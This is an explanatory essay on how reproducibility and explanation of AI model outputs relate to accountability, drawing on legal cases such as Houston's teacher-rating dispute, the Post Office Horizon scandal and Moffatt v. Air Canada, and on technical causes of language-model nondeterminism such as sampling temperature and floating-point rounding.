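# Reproducibility and explanation of AI model outputs as foundations for accountability

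## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for a model's output?

Accountability for an AI model's output concerns who must answer when the output harms someone, to whom, and what can follow if the answer is poor. The question comes up wherever organisations let a model influence decisions about people, such as in lending, hiring, medicine and policing. Engineers, lawyers and regulators often treat reproducibility and explanation as the foundations of accountability, though it may not need either. Reproducibility means that the same model gives the same output when run again on the same input under recorded conditions. An explanation is an account of how the output came about.

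A loan refusal illustrates most of the difficulties. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank sends her details to a model it bought from a software company, and the model estimates the risk that she will default. A credit officer decides the estimated risk is too high and refuses the loan. The applicant thinks the refusal is wrong and complains.

### Actors and forums

Much of the writing on algorithms borrows its idea of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper by the political scientist Mark Bovens about the institutions of the European Union. The paper describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. If the applicant takes her complaint to a financial ombudsman, the bank is the actor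 and the ombudsman is the forum. The bank hands over the score, the file and its lending rules. The ombudsman asks why the score counted for so much, and the bank may have to reconsider the application or pay compensation.

This definition is deliberately narrow. A bank that publishes a description of its credit model is transparent but not accountable in Bovens's sense, because no particular body has to examine the description. Consulting customers before the model goes live does not qualify either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, but bad publicity can be enough, and a body other than the forum may impose the penalty. An ombudsman without formal powers can therefore still count as a forum. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US government agency,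 sets out a similar structure, in which information leads to independent evaluation and then to consequences.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that someone harmed by faulty conduct almost always deserves a place in the forum. The applicant can question the bank, but she usually cannot impose consequences if it answers badly. For that she needs an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

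People also use "accountable" as praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. A conscientious bank might have the virtue even in a country where no forum could hold it to account. The mechanism is easier to check, because one can find out whether a forum exists and what it can do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The credit officer caused the refusal but may have had no way of knowing that the score was wrong, and was hardly free if bank policy forbids staff to overrule the model. Some philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when no human had enough control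 to deserve the blame.

Legal liability is the duty to compensate. It often follows blame, but under strict liability a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves fault, so it can owe damages when no one in it deserves blame. Similarly, a bank may have to explain to its regulator an error that no employee could have foreseen.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and several others, whereas in discussions of human oversight the word usually means the person at the screen, in this case the credit officer. The applicant, who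 never uses the system, is the affected person.

| Role | Controls | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (software company) | Training data, the model itself, when it changes | How the bank uses the score, what becomes of applicants |
| Deployer (bank) | Whether to buy, what data to send, how high a risk to accept | Training data, changes inside the model |
| Operator (credit officer) | Whether to follow the score, if the bank allows a choice | How the score arose |
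| Affected person (applicant) | Whether to complain or contest | The score, the bank's threshold, the model |

The pattern also appears outside banking. In AI hiring, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), applicants can file complaints and contest decisions but have no access to the scoring, while vendors control the tools but see little of how they perform across employers. Language models add another gap in what each organisation in the chain can see. Each can attach standing instructions, known as system prompts, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own.

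The bank's position is weaker than the table suggests, because the provider may change the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested language models from several providers on a task similar to lending, in which they decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The prompts were identical to the byte, so their wording cannot explain the difference, but Facchini could not establish what the provider had changed. A bank in this position is accountable for a system that somebody else controls, and its test results may be for a model that is no longer in use.

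Responsibility along such a chain tends to weaken unless it is deliberately assigned. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), actors in a modular supply chain take responsibility only for the components they control directly and may ignore harm elsewhere. Blame can also fall on whoever is closest to the failure. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes human supervisors who are blamed for failures they have no real power to prevent. A credit officer with thirty seconds per file would be a fair example. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers a more reasonable rule, under which the regulated user, here the bank, remains primarily responsible and the others answer in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Applying that rule requires finding out who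 knew and controlled what, which depends on the technical details.

### How a model produces an output

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program compares the function's outputs with past examples, such as loans that customers did or did not repay, and adjusts the parameters so that the outputs fit the examples better. Inference is running the function on a new input after training.

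A toy credit model might compute

s = −4 + 2*d* + 0.8*m*

where *d* is the applicant's debt as a share of yearly income and *m* is the number of payments she missed last year. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns s into a probability of default. If her debt is half her income and she missed one payment, s is −2.2 and the probability is about 10%. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 8%. Without the missed payment the figure would have been under 5%, and she would have had her loan. The numbers −4, 2 and 0.8 came out of the provider's training, while the 8% was the bank's own choice. Real credit models use many more inputs, and often no one can read them off a line like this, but the division of labour is the same.

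Nothing in that calculation is random. A large language model works differently. Suppose the provider sells the bank one of these instead, to read the application file and write a recommendation. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

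The sum runs over all tokens, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the text so far is "The bank should", and only three continuations are at all likely: "refuse" with a score of 2, "approve" with 1 and "request" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.7, the setting Facchini used wherever the provider accepted one, they are about 77%, 18% and 4%. The same file would then produce "refuse" in roughly three runs out of four, and the rest of the recommendation would depend on which word was picked, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Lowering the temperature towards zero makes the software pick the top token every time. The outputs should then be identical, although small numerical differences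 on the provider's servers can still change them.

### Correct, reliable, reproducible, explainable

Correctness, reliability, reproducibility and explainability are often mentioned together, and a complaint about a loan can go wrong if the parties confuse them. An output is correct if it matches the facts or the standard it should meet. A system's reliability is how consistently it gives acceptable outputs over many cases, including repeated runs and small changes of input. Reproducibility can be exact, when a re-run gives the same tokens, or statistical, when only the distribution of outputs stays the same. An output is explainable if someone can describe how it arose in terms a person can follow.

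Each can be present without the others:

- The toy formula returns 10% every time for an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment, so the output is reproducible, easy to explain and wrong.
- A language model recommends refusing a hopelessly indebted applicant on one run and approving her on the next four. The first output was correct, and the system is unreliable.
- Another language model words its recommendation differently on every run but reaches a sound decision each time, which makes it reliable without being exactly reproducible.
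- A network with millions of parameters gives the same score on every run, though nobody can put into words why.
- The bank draws lots among borderline applicants. Anyone can explain the procedure, and a second draw may well choose someone else.

Correctness is hard to establish in lending because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank does not learn whether she would have. Reproducibility is much easier to test, which is probably part of its appeal to auditors, but a successful re-run shows only that the model would produce the output again. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) accordingly treat reproducibility and explainability as aids to an audit. They define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against a standard, and hold that a system can be auditable even if it is not inherently explainable.

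Explaining an output is also different from justifying it, and Bovens asks for both. "The missed payment took your risk from 5% to 10%, and our limit is 8%" explains the refusal, but it doesn't show whether the payment was really missed, whether one missed payment should weigh so heavily, or why the limit is 8%. A bank could explain that its model marked the applicant down for her postcode and still have no defence if postcodes in that city correlate with ethnicity. Conversely, if her income plainly cannot cover the repayments, the bank can justify refusing her without knowing how the model reached its figure.

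Under Bovens's definition, the actor must explain and justify its *conduct*. The bank's conduct includes buying the model, testing it or not, choosing the limit, and deciding whether officers may overrule the score. Much of this leaves records that are unrelated to the model's internal workings.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were making it normal for nobody to answer for harm, and she named four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated these barriers for machine learning.

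She called the first "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a computer system that no one can easily say whose fault a failure was. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Machine learning adds more contributors, since one group may choose the data, another train the model, and both may build on components from a third company. For large organisations, Bovens suggests holding the organisation itself to account and letting it work out internally who did what. That works well enough inside the bank, but it helps less when the bank and the provider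 blame each other.

"Bugs" are the second barrier, because programmers had come to speak of errors as natural hazards for which nobody could be at fault. The excuse is more plausible with a statistical model, because some errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed tumour as expected. A bank could likewise tell the applicant that a few wrongful refusals in every hundred are within specification and hers was one. But even if the individual error was unavoidable, somebody decided that this error rate was good enough for lending and whether refused applicants would get a second look, and could have decided otherwise.

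People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when they tell someone that "the system" turned them down. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that a company may similarly blame a harmful output on chance. This is a weak excuse for a language model's output, because someone set the temperature or accepted the default, and someone relied on a single sampled output.

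The last barrier, ownership without liability, is the least technical. Software companies claim full property rights in their products while their licences disclaim responsibility for what those products do, and some invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. The bank's contract might bar it from inspecting the model and exclude any damages for wrong scores. Being able to reproduce and explain the applicant's score would not change those terms. Cooper and colleagues would rather change the law to impose strict liability for a range of harms that many people contribute to. Liability would fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, so that victims no longer bear the losses caused by bad luck.

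## Why does it matter for responsibility whether an output can be checked and repeated?

Most law, and nearly all moral blame, depends on causation, control and foreseeability, although strict liability would spare a victim from having to prove fault. Courts also require proof. The argument for reproducibility as a foundation of accountability is that if nobody can check or repeat a model's output, a complainant can't show any of these things, so nobody is held responsible for the harm. This assumes that re-running the model is the only way to get the evidence, and people disagree about whether it is.

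### What a re-run contributes

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. This test takes seconds with the toy credit formula. Re-running it without the missed payment puts the applicant below the bank's limit. If the missed payment was a stranger's and was recorded in the applicant's file by mistake, that mistake caused the refusal.

A sampled output is harder. Suppose a language model recommends refusal in 77% of runs on the faulty file and in 30% of runs on the corrected one. No single re-run can settle what would have happened on the day, because the corrected file also produces a refusal now and then. An investigator can only compare rates. If p₁ is the refusal rate with the error and p₀ the rate without it, the probability that the error made the difference, in a case that ended in refusal, is

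(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

on the assumption that the error never helps an applicant. Here it comes to 61%, enough for a civil court that asks whether something is more likely than not. If the corrected file had drawn a refusal in 50% of runs, the figure would be 35% and the applicant would probably lose. Courts already know this arithmetic from cases about toxic chemicals and disease. It requires only statistical reproducibility and enough runs.

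Known error rates matter most for judging whether harm was foreseeable. If a bank tests its model on old applications and finds that it turns away 3 in every 100 sound applicants, the bank can expect it to turn away about 300 of the next year's 10,000 sound applicants, though it can't predict which ones. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company should take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The error rate supplies that probability, so the formula can't be applied without it. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $2,000, the expected loss is $60 per sound applicant, and a bank that won't pay $15 a file for a second look that would catch the mistake is careless by this test.

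Reproducibility contributes less to control. Re-running the system with one setting changed at a time can show who could have altered the result. The bank might have been able to by choosing a higher limit, or perhaps only the provider could have, by training the model differently. But the bank can switch the system off, or decide not to buy it, whether or not its outputs can be repeated.

A dated record can establish what the system produced, but establishing whether the output was right takes a re-run or independent evidence, such as bank statements that show whether an applicant missed a payment. A re-run is necessary only when the independent evidence is missing, and even then the law can shift the burden of proof, as the EU's new product liability rules do in some cases.

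### Matthias's responsibility gap

Better evidence might not help assign responsibility for what some machines do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold either the manufacturer or the operator responsible for the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning while in use. Normally the operator answers for what a machine does if it behaves as the manufacturer described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. Both rules depend on someone controlling the machine, which requires being able to know how it will behave. But a learning system changes its behaviour in response to inputs its makers never saw, so neither they nor the operator can predict it. In Matthias's view, society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

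Repeating an output does not close this gap, because Matthias's condition concerns what people could know before the harm, and a re-run happens after it. A saved copy of the model may give the same harmful answer every time, even though nobody could have expected it the first time. If the system keeps learning, the version that caused the harm soon disappears unless someone saved it.

Critics mostly dispute the inference that if outputs are unpredictable, nobody is to blame for them. The bank in the example can foresee some 300 wrongful refusals and goes ahead anyway. It doesn't need to know which applicants will be refused to be responsible, any more than a drunk driver needs to foresee hitting a particular pedestrian. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that automated cars and weapons mostly act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise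 them and can stop or update them, and that those people are responsible much as a supervisor is. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, would close the gap by having someone of sufficient rank agree to accept responsibility before anyone deploys the machine.

These replies work better for liability than for blame. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer serious harm want someone to punish, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be no one who deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability from the duties to explain oneself in private, to explain oneself in public, and to prevent future harm. A society could ensure that people meet those duties and still have nobody to blame. Accountability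 in Bovens's sense would still be possible, since it does not require a culprit.

### The Houston teachers

A dispute over schoolteachers' jobs led an American court to consider what follows when nobody outside a company can repeat its calculation. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to students' test results. A private company, SAS, produced the scores with software called EVAAS. In outline, EVAAS compared the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average for that grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result from −1 up to 1 counted as no detectable difference, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the bottom category.

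In 2012 the Houston school district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered their claims under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking property without due process of law. Most of the teachers had a property interest in their jobs.

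SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. It also conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores with the information available to them. The plaintiffs' expert, who had far greater access to the code, could not replicate them either. The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". If one wrong score could change all the others, a teacher would need the data behind everyone's scores to verify her own.

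He relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, about two air traffic controllers the government had dismissed for drug use. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They could cross-examine the testing laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. Questions about general methods could not reveal whether someone had mixed up these particular samples.

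The district replied that the Constitution did not require teachers to be able to replicate scores "down to the last decimal point". That is quite reasonable as a point about numerical precision, but Smith answered that EVAAS scores went to two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99, yet they received different ratings. How closely a re-run must match the original therefore depends on how small a difference can change the institution's decision. The bank with the 8% limit has the same problem with an applicant at 8.01%.

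The ruling was narrow. The district had asked for summary judgment, which means a decision in its favour without a trial. Smith refused this on one claim, procedural due process, because on the evidence before him teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correctly calculated. He granted it on every other claim, and he did not find that any teacher's score was wrong. The teachers lost their argument that the scores were not a rational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even ones with marginal results. Smith also did not order SAS to disclose its code. He wrote that when a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. Under the EU Court of Justice's 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a court or authority instead weighs the secret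 against the person's right to information.

The parties settled in October 2017. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge the score. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its vendor contract in 2016, as Loewus (2017) notes in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. Under the settlement, it could return to value-added scores if teachers could check them.

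### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain's Post Office cases, the accused bore the risk that an uncheckable number was wrong, whereas in Houston the institution that relied on the number bore it. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran many of these branches had to make up the difference when a branch held less money than Horizon recorded, and the Post Office often concluded that they had stolen the missing money. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon data, and some went to prison. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so.

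Before 2000, a prosecutor or any other party relying on a document produced by a computer had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the contents. Otherwise the document was inadmissible under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the relevant part of which is quoted in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since then the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

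In principle, a defendant needs little to rebut this presumption, and the prosecution must then prove to the criminal standard that the evidence is reliable, according to *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. But this was difficult for sub-postmasters because they could see the shortfall but not what produced it. Computer Weekly reports the barrister Paul Marshall's explanation that defendants had to tell a jury about problems with Horizon when they could only point to the shortfalls. Fujitsu's fault records could have helped to establish whether Horizon was reliable, but the law allowed courts to assume that it was.

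It is uncertain how many convictions resulted from the presumption itself. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the journalist's blog Post Office Scandal, reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Some lawyers think that proper disclosure by the prosecution would have prevented the miscarriages of justice without a change in the law. The Court of Appeal supported that view in 2021, when it quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure. Still, a prosecutor who is allowed to assume that the computer works has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't.

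### Has the law changed?

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, and to exclude breathalyser readings and anything a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in policing, responded with a scale that runs from rule-based systems to complex probabilistic AI. Courts would scrutinise the evidence more closely as the systems became more complex, and the burden would move to the prosecution.

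Opponents of the presumption then turned to the Victims and Courts Bill. On 11 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it, according to the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. On 10 March she tried a more flexible version, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied of its reliability.

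According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through legislation. He also passed on her findings about other countries. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols. Hansard also records two other peers' concerns. Lord Keen complained that the government had had long enough, nearly a year after its call for evidence closed. Baroness Kidron raised the problem of how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment as well.

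The rules have not yet filled the gap. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, but it concerned compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. The *12 June 2026 minutes* contain nothing on computer evidence. At that meeting the committee approved *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, but they did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore still appears to be the law in December 2026. Arbuthnot had complained in March that the minister's plan would leave it in place anyway.

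A proposed Rule 707 for American federal courts would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard that expert witnesses must meet. One factor in that standard is a method's known error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal but did not recommend action on it in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), and planned to study it further.

### Human decisions cannot be re-run either

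A credit officer who refused a loan cannot make the same decision again under the same conditions, because she remembers the file and cannot be returned to her earlier state. People are also less consistent than they suppose. *Noise* (Kahneman et al., 2016) cites software developers whose estimates for the same task on two separate days differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. Courts routinely hold such people responsible, so demanding more of a model can look like a double standard.

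When a person makes a decision, questioning can take the place of a re-run. The officer can answer under oath, and a tribunal can compare her answers with the file and with what a competent colleague would have done. Houston's teachers had a legal right to cross-examine every adverse witness, but that right was of little use against a secret formula.

But the reasons people give may not be the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and none mentioned its position as a reason. An officer's sincere explanation of a refusal could be just as mistaken, and courts accept such explanations partly because they have nothing better.

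A bank can often get better evidence about a model than about a loan officer. It can run the model on ten thousand files before it refuses anybody, change one field, and run them all again. It also has more reason to test the model, because an officer's quirks affect only her own cases, while a fault in a widely used model can affect applicants at every bank that bought it. The demand for re-runs is therefore mostly a demand to use evidence that is easy to get. Where re-running is impractical or impossible, the comparison with people suggests relying on the records, reasons and standard of care that courts use to judge people.

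### Wrong in the same way every time

A re-run can also reproduce a false output. If software reprints a branch's accounts from the same corrupted data, they will show the same false shortfall. In a footnote to the Houston opinion, Smith made a similar distinction between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own rules and from the right data, and whether the score measured good teaching. Replication would have helped the teachers only with the calculation.

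An error that can be reproduced is easier to investigate than an intermittent one, because investigators can vary the input to find the cause. Recognising it as an error still requires a standard from outside the system, such as a count of the cash in the till. The main danger is that a successful re-run may impress people more than it should. A prosecutor who could tell a jury that Horizon had produced the same figure ten times in a row would have sounded more convincing, even when the sub-postmaster was innocent.

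### An airline answers for its chatbot

Responsibility can also be assigned without anyone reproducing or explaining the output. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. According to a chatbot on the airline's website, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on the airline's own page, which the chatbot linked to, the fare could not be claimed after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

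Nobody re-ran the chatbot, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system it was. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline had to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. Matthias's puzzle about prediction did not arise, because the airline had this duty whether or not it could have foreseen the chatbot's particular sentence.

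Moffatt's claim needed proof of what the chatbot had written, though, and a screenshot supplied it. Anyone could see the mistake by comparing the screenshot with the airline's policy. But a Houston teacher had no published page to check a score of −2.01 against, and a sub-postmaster often had no books except the ones in dispute. If a stranger's missed payment is attributed to the loan applicant, she can contest it with her own bank statements, but to check a default risk of 10% she needs someone with access to the model.

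## Why can the same model give different answers to the same input?

Even someone with full access to a language model may not be able to reproduce its original answer. The model can recommend approving a credit application in the morning and refusing the same application in the afternoon, although nobody at the bank has changed anything. This variation comes from random sampling, rounding on the provider's servers, and changes to the system around the model. The credit officer can do little about it, so reproducibility depends on how much of it the bank and the provider can remove.

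### Sampling

The formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities is known as the softmax. When only two tokens are likely, it comes down to

p(approve) / p(refuse) = e^((z(approve) − z(refuse))/T)

so the temperature *T* shrinks or stretches the gap between the two scores. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. Two independent runs disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, or the other way round, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9. "Approve" then has a probability of 84%, and two runs disagree 26% of the time. At zero the model should approve every time.

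The bank could also run the model five times and take the majority answer, but two such votes would still disagree 27% of the time. Neither voting nor lowering the temperature reduces the model's underlying uncertainty about the applicant. A low temperature can even mislead an investigator. If the bank's system refused her at a temperature of 1, re-runs at zero would approve her every time and would not reveal the 30% chance of refusal.

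Another way to repeat a sampled output is to fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explained how developers could use a seed to get "(mostly) consistent" outputs, and described a code that showed when the company had changed its systems. OpenAI has since archived the guide. A user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the setting as deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and absent from another. Cohere, a smaller provider, still offers a seed setting.

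Deployers are also losing control of the temperature, so with some models only the provider can switch sampling off. Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), and the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models an economics exam, reports the same restriction on OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, which is arguably worse for accountability because a bank could record in good faith that it had used a temperature of zero when the setting had no effect.

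### Rounding and server load

Even where a temperature of zero works as intended, it often fails to make runs identical. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), language models answered each of 20 questions five times, taking a series of actions each time. At temperature zero, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took practically the same actions every time. Anthropic cautions in its *Glossary* that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature zero, including when customers use its models through another company's cloud.

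The underlying cause is rounding. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 has the same result, so the total is 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The example is close to reality, because many language models run in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three decimal digits, and computing one token's score involves a great many additions.

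The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models do thousands of calculations in concurrent threads. The GPU programs that a language model uses to generate text typically combine the threads' results in a fixed order, whichever finishes first. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same answer to the last bit. Some other GPU programs add each result as it arrives, so the order of the additions depends on which thread finishes first. This is a popular explanation for why the order changes from one run to the next when a language model generates text, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of it. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that the explanation is wrong for this case.

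According to He, what varies is how busy the server is:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. More traffic means larger batches.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic divide up the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the program may split a single sum between several cores and then combine their subtotals.
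3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions. One core that adds 1230, 4 and 4 gets 1230, but if a second core takes the two fours, the total is 1240.
4. The token scores therefore come out slightly different. Usually the same token stays on top, but two tokens that are nearly tied can swap places.
5. The model computes every later token from the text so far, so one changed token can send the rest of the answer in a different direction.

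What the bank's model writes about an applicant may depend on how many other customers were using the same servers at that moment, though their messages do not leak into the answer. The server would produce the same outputs if exactly the same requests arrived together again, but the bank can't see or recreate the other customers' requests.

He tested this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions. The most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, and readers would hardly notice the difference. The 992 runs also diverged later, so most of the variety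 came from other near-ties further into the text.

### How much does rounding change?

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect the accuracy and length of models' answers in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published at NeurIPS. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero on five sets of maths and programming problems. They tested each model on all twelve combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two reasoning models, varied the most. On 30 problems from a maths competition, the standard deviation across the combinations was 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its response to a given problem. For the two models that do not write out long reasoning, the figures were under 2 points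 and at most about 210 tokens.

Nine points on a test of 30 problems is only about three answers. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of the same model's responses diverged at some point, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point. Most changes in wording probably didn't affect the answer. But accuracy can also stay stable when some answers go from right to wrong and others go from wrong to right. Similarly, a bank's approval rate could stay the same while the decisions for individual applicants changed.

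Reasoning models are especially likely to give different answers because they write so much, and each token is another chance for a near-tie. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another. When they did the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven decimal digits, only 2.2% of responses to the 500 problems diverged. Using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs.

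Rounding matters at higher temperatures as well. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that rounding has a negligible effect on a token's probability when that probability is close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8, where a borderline loan decision would fall. A saved seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer. Suppose the seed produces the random number 0.701, and the software approves a loan whenever that number is below the probability of "approve". The model refuses if the probability comes out at 0.700, and approves if different rounding makes it 0.702. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that longer responses will generally be less deterministic even with a seed.

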